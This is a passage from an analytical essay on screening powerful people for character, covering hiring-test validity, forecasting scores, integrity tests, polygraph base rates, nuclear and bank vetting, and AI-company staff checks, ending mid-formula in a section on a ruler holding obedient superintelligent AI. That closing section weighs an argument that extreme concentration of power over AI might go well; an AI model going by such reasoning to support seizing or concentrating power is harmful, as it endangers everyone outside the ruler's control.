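The adjustment is needed when a company hires people by their test scores. If it hires only the higher-scoring half of its applicants, the spread of scores among its staff is 40% smaller than among the applicants. A test with a validity of 0.31 among all applicants would then show a correlation of only about 0.19 among the people hired, so researchers adjust the figure upwards. But in about 80% of studies, researchers had tested existing employees whom the company had chosen in some other way. These employees' scores varied nearly as much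 as applicants' scores, so little adjustment was needed. For ability tests, the adjustment had raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues omitted the adjustment, added other data and arrived at 0.31.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Range for 80% of workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Sample of the actual work | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
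| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.40 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against a fixed standard. An unstructured interview is more like an ordinary conversation. By the formula above, interviewers pick the better of two workers 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one. A board that chooses a chief executive based on the directors' impressions over dinner is using one of the weakest methods.

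In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that studies of ability tests from this century give an even lower validity, 0.23. They also find that a combination of six methods, including interviews, ability tests and integrity tests, has a validity of 0.61, which would pick the better of two workers 71% of the time. Leaving out the ability test lowers the validity only to 0.56.

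All these figures are based on supervisors' ratings of overall performance, which are a doubtful guide to character. A manager who takes foolish risks and gets lucky may be rated highly. Supervisors also agree less about managers than about other workers. Two ratings of the same manager correlate at about 0.46, compared with 0.61 for other workers.

A test should also be less useful for choosing among finalists for a top job than among ordinary applicants, because years of filtering will have made the finalists' scores more alike. Researchers had been overcorrecting for this problem, but it may be severe on a shortlist of senior people.

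### Judgment

Ability tests capture only part of judgment. Forecasting tournaments test it more directly by comparing people's probability estimates for events with what happens.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics in the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on about 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, and the better-known ones tended to be less accurate. From 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast events such as elections, wars and treaties.

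Researchers usually mark forecasts with the Brier score, which is

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

where N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Tetlock and Mellers used a version that doubles these numbers.)

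The score rewards people for saying what they really think. If you believe an event has a 70% chance, your expected score is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%, where lower is better. A forecaster could still cheat by copying someone better.

Tetlock found that forecasting skill lasts, with a correlation of about 0.65 between people's performance in one year and the next. The best 2%, called superforecasters, didn't fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. This may be partly because Tetlock and Mellers put them in teams together, which helped them. The 0.65 isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because it relates forecasting to later forecasting, and a job involves much else.

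Forecasting provides many results quickly, which is a great advantage over a leader's record in office. As an invented example, suppose one forecaster's true average score is 0.18 and another's is 0.22, and the gap between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of being ahead after 25 unrelated questions, and about a 2% chance after 100.

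It is much less clear that good forecasters make good decisions in office. Tournament questions have definite answers, usually within a year, and someone else chooses them. A head of government has to notice which questions matter. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had no past air strikes on nuclear missiles from which to estimate the risk of war, and his own choice would partly determine whether war broke out. Unlike tournament volunteers, officials also have to act on their forecasts while frightened or under pressure from allies. No study appears to have compared leaders' forecasting scores with their later decisions in office.

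A leader can also employ good forecasters. Listening to them may then matter more than the leader's own forecasting skill, but tournaments don't measure whether a leader listens.

### Integrity

Shops and other service businesses have used integrity tests for decades, mainly to avoid hiring thieves. Some tests include direct questions about attitudes to theft and past dishonesty. Others are meant to measure traits such as dependability without revealing their purpose to applicants.

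*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a report for an American defence research centre, gathered 665 estimates of how well such tests work. Based on 23 studies of about 6,700 job applicants, it estimated that the tests predicted supervisors' ratings with a validity of 0.41. The version in a psychology journal, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), gave the same figure and made a strong case for using the tests.

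Much of the data came from the companies that sell the tests. Ones and colleagues contacted every test publisher they could find, and some sent computer printouts of results that nobody had written up. Only 247 of the 665 estimates came from published studies or reviews. The published estimates were no lower than the unpublished ones, which is reassuring, but test publishers may also have written some of the published studies.

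In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with 104 studies that met stricter standards. They estimated the validity for job performance at only 0.15, or 0.18 after adjusting for the narrower range of scores among people who were hired. Studies by test publishers, who have a financial reason to withhold disappointing results, gave 0.27, compared with 0.12 for studies by others.

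Critics replied that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used an incomplete set of studies and counted some scales that weren't integrity tests. They added that the gap between publishers' results and others' need not be due to bias, since publishers might, for example, give the tests under better conditions. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their standards. Some kinds of study they had left out gave suspiciously high validities, up to 0.80 in studies involving lie detectors.

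Nobody has settled the dispute. *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (Sackett and Schmitt, 2012) couldn't explain the difference by chance, by the adjustments or by which studies each side excluded. Neither side had listed its data in enough detail for anyone else to check. The 0.31 in the table is not well established, because it is an average of the two conflicting results, which Sackett and colleagues put at 0.44 and 0.18 after their own adjustments.

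Misconduct is closer to what we mean by a lack of integrity than poor performance is. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity tests had an overall validity of 0.32 for predicting misconduct at work, but it was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when the evidence came from company records. The self-report figure is probably too high, because someone who is willing to admit on a test that they have stolen will also admit it in a survey, and the company-records figure is probably too low, because companies don't catch most thieves.

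A test that is good at predicting whether a shop assistant will steal may not predict whether a chief executive will honour a safety commitment that has become very expensive, because the temptations are different and senior people can often break a promise without violating any rule.

### Stability

Asking whether a candidate has ever had a mental illness seems like a simple way to judge stability. Psychiatrists at Duke University studied biographies of the 37 American presidents from 1776 to 1974 and concluded that 18 of them had. Depression was the most common disorder, affecting 24%, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Study posits presidents had mental illness* (2006). Thomas Jefferson, Ulysses Grant and Calvin Coolidge appear to have had social phobia, a severe fear of social situations.

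The overall rate of psychiatric illness among presidents was about the same as in the general public. A rule against candidates with a psychiatric history would have excluded almost half the presidents, including Abraham Lincoln, who had depression and whom historians usually rank among the greatest. It would also have excluded Franklin Pierce, who did badly. People who knew Grant, James Madison and Woodrow Wilson as young men might have expected them to achieve very little.

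A psychiatric history is a poor predictor partly because it can mean anything from a mild episode 30 years ago to a severe illness that is getting worse. Also, anyone who reached the presidency despite depression had probably found ways of coping with it. And some problems begin too late to detect beforehand. Pierce's son died in a railway accident shortly before the inauguration, and colleagues said Pierce was no longer the man who had campaigned for office.

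History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions* reports that at least ten presidents had psychiatric symptoms in office, and that in most of these cases the psychiatrists thought the disorder "probably impaired job performance". Jonathan Davidson, one of the psychiatrists, was more hopeful in History News Network's *West Wing Blues*, saying that people with depression could still function as president, if not at their best. The useful question for a board or cabinet is therefore whether someone can do the job now.

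The psychiatrists also found no national calamity caused by a president's illness. This is weak evidence that such illness is harmless, because it is hard to know what a healthy president would have done. Pierce signed the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which led to fighting over slavery in Kansas and helped bring on the Civil War, but a healthy Pierce might have signed it too.

Diagnosis from biographies is unreliable. The psychiatrists counted a disorder only if its symptoms were lasting, had been noticed by other people, and had affected the president's personality, relationships or work, but they never examined any of the presidents. In *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (Duke Today, 2018), Marvin Swartz, another of the psychiatrists, said that an ethicist at the American Psychiatric Association thought the paper should not have made diagnoses but found its conclusions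 cautious enough to be acceptable. Swartz also said that mental illness is different from unfitness for office.

*Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons* cites a study of the biographies of 46 statesmen and national leaders, of whom only 15.2% showed no sign of psychological disorder. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025) write in *Mental incapacity in high office* that a disorder doesn't in itself prevent effective leadership, but that many democracies have no clear standard for deciding when a leader is no longer fit to govern.

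Personality questionnaires are not much better. General measures of emotional stability have a validity of only 0.09 for predicting job performance. This rises to 0.23 when the questions ask how people behave at work, perhaps because someone can be calm in meetings and anxious at home. But most jobs rarely put people under extreme stress, so even a perfect measure of stability might not predict ordinary performance well.

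Simulations come closer to the conditions of a crisis. In an assessment centre, candidates work through realistic management tasks while trained observers rate them. Sackett and colleagues put the validity at 0.33, mostly for managers. However, they distinguish between how well people perform when trying their hardest and how they perform from day to day. Almost anyone who wants a job can stay polite for an afternoon, so doing so is weak evidence of how stable they would be after three bad years and very little sleep.

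### Searching for a rare trait

A board may care more about avoiding a terrible candidate than about finding the best one. This is hard because terrible candidates are rare, and what a test result means depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all candidates who have the trait.

In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 candidates have a severe trait, such as extreme callousness. A test catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

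| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Does not have it | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 118 | 882 | 1,000 |

Only 21 of the 118 people flagged, or 18%, have the trait. Of the 882 who pass, 9 have it, or about 1%, compared with 3% of everyone tested.

The test is very useful for someone filling a post. It still leaves 882 candidates, and choosing at random from them cuts the risk of appointing someone with the trait by two-thirds. If there are ten posts to fill, the chance of appointing at least one such person falls from 26% to about 10%. Turning down 97 harmless people may be reasonable when a single bad appointment could do enormous harm, particularly if many of the remaining candidates would do the job equally well.

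The same result proves very little about a person who is flagged, because more than four in five flags are wrong. It would be unjust to tell colleagues or newspapers that this person is dangerous, or to dismiss them from a job they already do well. Declining to appoint someone requires less proof than punishing them, because nobody has a right to be president.

A second test could help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, it would flag about 25 of the 118, of whom 15 would have the trait. But a person who talked their way past one test will probably do well on the next, so the two tests' mistakes are probably related.

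The test in this example is also far better than most real ones. If the trait and the test score both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.3, a test that flagged the same number of people would catch only about 9 of the 30. The rate would fall from 3% among everyone tested to 2.4% among those who passed, which might not be enough to justify using the test.

### Spies and lie detectors

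The problem gets much worse when the trait is rarer. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. All of them take a polygraph test, which records physical reactions such as heart rate while they answer questions. The calculation assumes the test is more accurate than the evidence suggests.

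If the examiners set the test to be sensitive, 8 of the 10 spies fail it, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. This test is about as accurate as the invented one for callousness, catching 80% of its targets and wrongly flagging 16% of everyone else. But one in 1,000 employees is a spy, whereas 30 in 1,000 candidates are callous, so only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If the examiners make the test less sensitive to spare loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

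The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. If agencies use it at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation, and no one should lose a job because of the test alone. Doctors often use an imperfect test this way, but they usually have a better one to use next. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

The evidence behind the polygraph is also poor. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate the test's accuracy were about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It is much easier to tell whether someone is lying about a theft they have just acted out than about whether they have ever betrayed a secret, and predicting whether they will betray one in future is harder still. Trained spies may also learn to control the reactions the machine records. Managers who trust the test too much could relax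 their other precautions, leaving the organisation less safe than before.

The polygraph may still have some use, because people who believe in it may confess or never apply for the job. But this effect would presumably fade if everyone knew how often the polygraph was wrong.

### Candidates who know the right answers

An intelligent candidate can usually see which answer on an integrity test sounds honest. If everyone exaggerated equally, the order of the scores would stay the same, but manipulative people may exaggerate more, and they are the ones the test is supposed to find. Suppose that half of the 30 people the test should catch in the invented example can fool it completely. People it should have caught then make up 2.2% of those who pass instead of 1%, and most of them are skilled liars.

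Ones and colleagues expected integrity tests to work less well in complex jobs, partly because applicants for those jobs would be better at faking. But the tests' validity for job performance was about the same, at 0.46 in complex jobs and 0.45 in simple ones. Only 11 of the 110 studies that identified the job covered complex jobs, and those 11 included just 754 people in total, so this is weak evidence about able candidates.

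Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures of dark traits that are hard to fake. One approach is to record reactions that people can't easily control, such as how much their pupils widen at distressing pictures, how strongly they startle at a sudden noise or how their brains respond to frightened faces. Psychopathic people differ from others on several of these measures, but the average differences between groups are usually small. Another approach is to stage a temptation without telling the person it is a test, as some police forces do with their officers. This is expensive, and most people would find it hard to accept in a company or parliament.

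A measure that is hard to fake can still predict behaviour less well than one that is easy to fake. Pupil size, for example, is hard to fake, but it also depends on tiredness, medicine and light. If this noise is large enough, a questionnaire will predict behaviour better, even though some people lie on it.

Former colleagues are a more practical source. They have seen how the candidate behaves on ordinary days, and researchers have generally found that ratings of personality by people who know someone at work predict performance better than self-ratings. Asking several colleagues helps. If two people's ratings have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

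kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between two raters is 0.46, the figure for managers, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.81. But this assumes that the raters make independent errors. If the candidate chooses the raters, or they are all afraid of a powerful former boss, adding more raters makes the average look more reliable without making it more accurate. People who worked under the candidate probably know more about any cruelty than people the candidate was trying to impress.

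Language models could also estimate a candidate's personality without asking the candidate, by reading their speeches, emails or interviews. Recent attempts have had mixed results. Jianfeng Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave several models the transcripts of 555 interviews, and the highest correlation with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire was 0.27. Aidan Wright and colleagues did better using short accounts of people's thoughts and daily lives. The models' ratings agreed with people's descriptions of themselves about as well as ratings by friends and relatives usually do.

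If the reason for using a model is that people lie on questionnaires, matching their questionnaire answers is a weak test of the model. These studies also measured broad traits such as extraversion, not whether people keep promises under pressure. Speechwriters often write politicians' speeches, and any candidate can now ask an AI model to write an essay that sounds humble and conscientious. Private messages would be more revealing, but few people would hand them over.

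### How little is known about people at the top

Researchers have tested almost none of these methods on people who went on to run countries or large companies. Most of the evidence on integrity tests, for example, comes from service businesses, especially shops.

This is hard to fix because there are so few leaders. To have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.3, a study needs about 85 people, and there are far fewer leading AI companies than that. Researchers could test several thousand junior officials and young managers and follow them for decades, but only a handful would reach the top. They could find out sooner whether the tests predict behaviour one or two levels down, among ministers, division heads and senior researchers. There are enough of these people to study, and some of them already make dangerous decisions.

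## What has screening achieved in posts of high trust?

Few governments screen their leaders, but many screen lower-ranking people who could do enormous harm. Since the early 1960s, the United States has screened the people who handle its nuclear weapons, and European regulators decide who may sit on bank boards. Both schemes screen for honesty and good judgment, and both have run long enough to show what can go wrong.

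### Who may handle a nuclear weapon

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets the rules for the American scheme. People who have access to a weapon and know enough to damage or launch it, such as bomber pilots and missile crews, hold "critical" posts. Guards and crane operators, who have access without that knowledge, hold "controlled" posts. Cooks and clerks need no certificate. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 10,603 certified people at the end of 2016, plus 36,464 Air Force guards who had met a separate standard.

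Certification works like this:

1. An officer, usually the unit's commander, checks that the person has recently passed a security investigation.
2. Medical staff search the person's health records for anything that could affect reliability.
3. The officer reads the personnel file, interviews the person and makes the decision. Drug testing is compulsory.
4. Certified people must report anything that might make them or a colleague unreliable. The officer has to keep observing them, and investigators repeat the security check every five years.
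5. If doubts arise, the officer can suspend someone for up to a year or move to withdraw the certificate. A more senior official reviews every withdrawal.

People in some command posts must also take random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). However, the National Research Council thought the polygraph was too inaccurate for screening employees.

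The rules require "emotional stability, personal integrity, sound judgment", which is very close to what we have called character, but they include no standard test of any of the three. The officer makes a common-sense decision about the whole person, and losing confidence in someone is reason enough to remove them. The Energy Department, which oversees production of the weapons, has a sister programme that goes further. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes yearly reviews by a supervisor and yearly medical assessments, and the programme also uses a psychological test and interview.

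Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the armed services withdrew about 66,000 certificates between 1975 and 1990. They removed 4% to 5% of certified people a year until 1983, and about 3% a year by 1990.

| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | Share |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 20% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 16% |
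| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 11% |
| Negligence | 8% |

About two-thirds of these people lost their certificates over drugs, alcohol, negligence or trouble with the law. The programme seems to work mostly by detecting bad conduct rather than predicting it. Abrams thinks removals fell mainly because the armed forces introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981.

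The 1990 figures don't establish Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. That is the number removed over the whole year, and those who lost their certificates for lack of motivation were not necessarily unstable. But the figure leaves out everyone whose problems went unnoticed.

In 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards whom the programme had removed or rejected, and found that 2,628 of them, or 83%, could now qualify. Some had recovered from an illness, and others had been disqualified under rules that no longer existed, including one about hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards, so it had a reason to be lenient.

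### What the programme missed

In just over a year from January 1989, three certified men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed seven people between them, and a fourth shot himself in a guard tower. Two of the killers belonged to crews responsible for firing a submarine's nuclear missiles. One of the two drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

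These killings don't show that certified people were more dangerous than others. The American murder rate was then about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, the 77,000 or so certified people would have committed about seven murders a year. We would need a national count of murders by certified people to know whether they committed more or fewer. The case does show how much the programme relies on people reporting their friends.

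Screening apparently did not expose cheating among missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Agents investigating a drug case found answers to the officers' monthly tests on their phones, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The inquiry grew to 100 officers suspected of cheating or of knowing about it and keeping quiet, and it cleared nine of them. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so nearly half of them may have been involved. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership* reports that investigators said the cheating might never have been discovered without the drug case.

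The officers didn't need to cheat to reach the 90% pass mark, but commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions, so officers felt they had to get everything right. The Observer-Reporter also reports that investigators thought the officers had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived, and that instructors had led trainees to expect help. Better screening at the start would hardly have prevented this, because the pressure affected ordinary officers, not just a few dishonest ones.

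Some senior officers also behaved badly. MacDonald (2014), in *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise*, recalls that a general lost his command after drunken behaviour on a trip to Russia, and that a deputy head of US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, lost his post after passing counterfeit gambling chips. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Fox News, that court-martial rates in the missile force in 2011 and 2012 were more than twice those in the whole Air Force. Closer supervision may explain some of that difference, since it uncovers offences that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

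Frequent inspections can also distract from the purpose of screening. GAO reports that they had left nuclear units more concerned with preparing for the next inspection than with whether their people were reliable. Some units suspended people for a sprained ankle or an eye appointment, and some conscientious staff avoided medical treatment because they did not want to let their team down.

Nobody is known to have fired an American nuclear weapon without authority, which is the result that matters most, but that was also true before the screening programme began. Codes, locks and rules against leaving one person alone with a weapon would also stop most people who tried, so we can't tell how much screening has contributed.

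### Who may run a bank

Bank directors have more in common with the heads of AI companies, because they make large decisions under commercial pressure and can harm people outside the firm. Banks in Britain must get regulators' approval before appointing a senior manager. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, decides on most of the top posts at large banks, with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulators judge integrity on evidence including criminal records, references covering the past six years, earlier dismissals and whether the candidate has been frank with regulators.

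The European Central Bank decides who is fit to serve on the boards of the euro area's largest banks. Its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) lists the criteria as experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, time for the job and how well the board works as a whole. Reputation mostly means having no convictions, investigations or past sanctions. A candidate with a clean record normally passes this part, so it can't distinguish someone with unusual integrity from someone who has never faced a serious temptation or has never been caught.

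Timing also affects how easy it is to refuse someone. According to Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes new guide to suitability assessment of bank managers*, 8 of the 21 countries in the system required banks to apply for approval before appointing a director, and the other 13 only afterwards. Turning down a director who has already started work is more embarrassing. Approval isn't final, though, because directors must remain of good repute for as long as they serve, and the ECB can remove them at any time (European Central Bank, 2024). Banks must also report new facts that cast doubt on a director's suitability (European Central Bank, *Reassessing the suitability of bank directors*, 2022).

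Formal refusals are rare, partly because candidates who expect one tend to withdraw. The Irish Times' *Financial firms pull 18 top appointments amid Central Bank pressure* reports that Ireland's central bank took part in 74 assessments in 2018, and that 18 candidates, almost a quarter, withdrew, up from eight in 2017 and five in 2016. But Ireland has more than 21,000 posts that need approval, so these 74 were probably the cases that worried the bank most.

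Some Irish firms suspected the central bank of delaying decisions until candidates gave up, which would spare it from defending a refusal. Andrea Enria, a former head of banking supervision at the ECB, rejected this in a review described in The Irish Times' *Spotlight on Central Bank's vetting process should lower risk of groupthink* (2024). Applications took 24 days on average, and the bank dealt with 98% of them within 90 days. These figures are less reassuring about difficult cases than ordinary ones, because the bank could delay every candidate it disliked and still finish 98% of applications on time.

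British regulators have approved some people they later regretted approving. In 2010 they interviewed and accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank, which nearly collapsed three years later. In 2015 they approved Jes Staley as chief executive of Barclays. They fined him in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and later banned him from senior posts for misleading them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They learned much more about Staley from his conduct in office than from the initial screening.

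### The people nobody appointed

We can't judge whether a test works from a list of bad directors who passed it, because we also need to know how the rejected candidates would have acted in the post. They never held it, so there is no record to check.

The refusal rate is no better as a guide, because a regulator that screens better can refuse fewer people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people who want to be directors are dishonest. A lax regulator catches 10 of them, so it refuses 1% of candidates and lets 40 dishonest ones through. A strict regulator's reputation deters 45 of the 50 from applying, and the regulator catches four of the other five. It refuses only 0.4% of candidates and lets one dishonest person through. Strictness may also deter honest candidates who don't want strangers examining their finances and health, and they too would be missing from the figures.

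Researchers could partly solve this problem if regulators assigned candidates at random to officials who differ in strictness. Suppose strict and lenient officials each review 1,000 similar candidates. The strict officials approve 900, of whom 24 later commit serious misconduct, and the lenient officials approve 980, of whom 40 do. The 80 extra people approved account for 16 extra cases of misconduct, a rate of 20%, compared with less than 3% among the people the strict officials approved. The strict officials would then be turning away riskier people, although 64 of those 80 would not have committed serious misconduct.

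Such studies need comparable records. PwC Legal describes draft EU rules from February 2026 that would set the minimum contents of the questionnaires and CVs that banks send to regulators, which should make candidates easier to compare.

### Nobody certifies a president

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but the programme that covers the crews who would carry out the order does not cover the president. Occasional Planet (2017) quotes Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, as having "no doubt" that Donald Trump would fail it. Blair was judging from a distance, though, and the programme might also have excluded better-regarded presidents. Bunk notes that John F. Kennedy was secretly taking powerful drugs for Addison's disease. A missile officer on the same drugs could well have faced suspension, yet Kennedy was one of the more cautious people in the room during the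 Cuban missile crisis.

Air University's *Worried About POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* points out that a president can't physically carry out an attack if advisers oppose it, but the armed forces train launch crews to follow valid orders promptly. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

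Voters, parties, boards and investors choose most leaders, and none of them has to test candidates. A company's board may pay psychologists to assess candidates for chief executive, but it can ignore the results. The US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident in the country for 14 years. Adding a test of character would probably require a constitutional amendment.

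Rules about incapacity apply only after someone has taken office. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, adopted in 1967, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice-president takes over at once. If the president disagrees, the vice-president and cabinet have four days to repeat their declaration, and Congress then has about three weeks to decide. The president returns to power unless two-thirds of each house sides with the vice-president. Nobody has used this procedure against a president's will.

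Removing a president under the Twenty-fifth Amendment is harder than removing one by impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House before a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The amendment suits a president in a coma, whose incapacity no one would dispute, but not one who is reckless or dishonest and still has supporters. It also relies on cabinet members, whom the president chose and can dismiss. A company board can usually dismiss a chief executive without proving incapacity.

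### Diagnosis from a distance

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not. Hardly any of them could have examined him, and those who disliked him were probably more likely to answer. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which forbids members to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have permission.

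The rule protects public figures from political attacks presented as medicine, and may also protect patients who would be less willing to see a psychiatrist if the profession looked partisan. In 2017 a group of psychiatrists and other mental health specialists broke with it by publishing a book about Trump, arguing that they had a duty to warn the public of danger. Critics of the rule also point out that a manipulative person can mislead an examiner, while anyone can observe a public figure's conduct over many years. Evidence that colleagues' ratings predict performance better than self-ratings gives this argument some support. But the rule still allows people who have worked with a leader to describe cruelty or broken promises, which doesn't require a diagnosis.

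### Whoever controls the test

Iran screens presidential candidates for character. Its constitution requires a president to be trustworthy and pious and to have a good past record, and the Guardian Council decides who qualifies. In 2021 the council approved seven of the 592 people who registered. It rejected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former president, and Ali Larijani, a former speaker of parliament. The supreme leader directly appoints half of the council's members, so the integrity test gives him influence over who may run.

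Other governments have misused screening in less obvious ways. Abrams reports that the Soviet Union picked recruits with politically "sound" backgrounds for its missile forces, and that Russians, barely half the population, held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. Soviet psychiatrists also declared dissidents insane, including Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had criticised the government. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after he had opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The US government annulled that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair.

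Someone who fails such a test in the United States may have little recourse. Open Casebook describes security clearance decisions as "often opaque, discretionary, and difficult to challenge". The D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, held that judges can't review the Energy Department's refusal to certify someone for nuclear work unless a law specifically allows such review.

This danger is hard to remove. An officer who can act on a loss of confidence may catch an unsuitable person who has broken no rule, but can also use that power to get rid of a critic. Published criteria and a right of appeal make abuse harder, but a clever candidate can use them to learn what to hide. The danger of abuse is greater in an election because the officials running the test may owe their jobs to one of the candidates. Letting voters see the results and decide for themselves would be safer, though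 a biased report released a week before polling day could still do a lot of damage.

### Inside AI companies

AI companies publish little about how they vet staff. They don't usually say what disqualifies someone, how many people fail or whether they repeat the checks. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models. The code includes background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to a model's unreleased parameters, the numbers that make it work. That year Anthropic said that the security standard for its most capable models was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

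These checks mainly guard against theft and spying. A researcher with no criminal record and no links to a foreign government would pass, even if they were willing to hide a bad test result before a release.

No public rule appears to require anything like the nuclear programme for the people who run these companies. A chief executive with access to the parameters might fall under the same background checks as other employees. Companies listed in the US must disclose certain bankruptcies, criminal convictions and breaches of securities law by their directors and executives from the previous ten years, but investors may appoint such people anyway. Companies that do classified work for the US government, as SpaceX does, need a top manager with a security clearance. That involves a real investigation, but it is meant to find out whether someone can keep secrets, not whether they would make good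 decisions about a dangerous model.

A board could copy the continuing observation used in the nuclear programme, which is the programme's more useful part. Each year it could ask senior staff in confidence whether the chief executive had misled them or overridden a safety rule, and it could suspend the chief executive while it investigated their answers. The experience at Bangor and Malmstrom suggests that many colleagues would keep quiet, particularly if their shares in the company were worth millions. If the chief executive controlled the board, the directors might also be unable to act on what they heard.

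## If humans keep control of AI, how much depends on who rules?

Even Stalin needed soldiers, clerks and farmers, but a ruler with obedient AI far more capable than people might need nobody. If no rival had comparable AI, and the ruler could use it to avoid ageing, that person could decide everyone's future indefinitely. A ruler's character could then matter more than it ever has. How much more depends on how differently people would behave in that position, which nobody has ever held.

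### The case for optimism

Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that most people would use such power well. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The argument runs like this:

1. Most cruelty by past rulers served greed, fear or ignorance. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Kings who lost power could expect to die, often along with their families. A Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple his region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled it for years.
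2. Secure power over obedient AI would remove these causes. The ruler would have more wealth than anyone could use, no rebels to fear and an adviser that knew the truth.
3. Most people wish others at least slightly more good than harm. That would be enough, because the ruler could make everyone rich with a single instruction.
4. The ruler would have centuries to reflect, and would hear criticism without being in danger from the critics. People tend to grow wiser in such conditions.

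Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%, but acknowledges that these are guesses. Herd would prefer that nobody took the gamble, but thinks one ruler would be less dangerous than giving everyone AI that could invent new weapons.

The historical evidence for the first step is thin. Herd's longest example is about Russian serf owners, who seem to have been selfish but rarely sadistic, and it relies entirely on answers from AI models. Mao's famine fits the argument only partly, because Mao was badly informed but had dismissed the minister who tried to inform him. The Holocaust fits worse, because murdering millions of people used trains and guards that Germany could have used in the war. Racial ideology might count as a kind of ignorance, but Nazi leaders had many chances to learn better. One reader of Tom Davidson's Forethought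 article thought that Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he wanted with AI.

There is also a gap between the second step and the third. Suppose a ruler helps other people whenever

w × b > c + d

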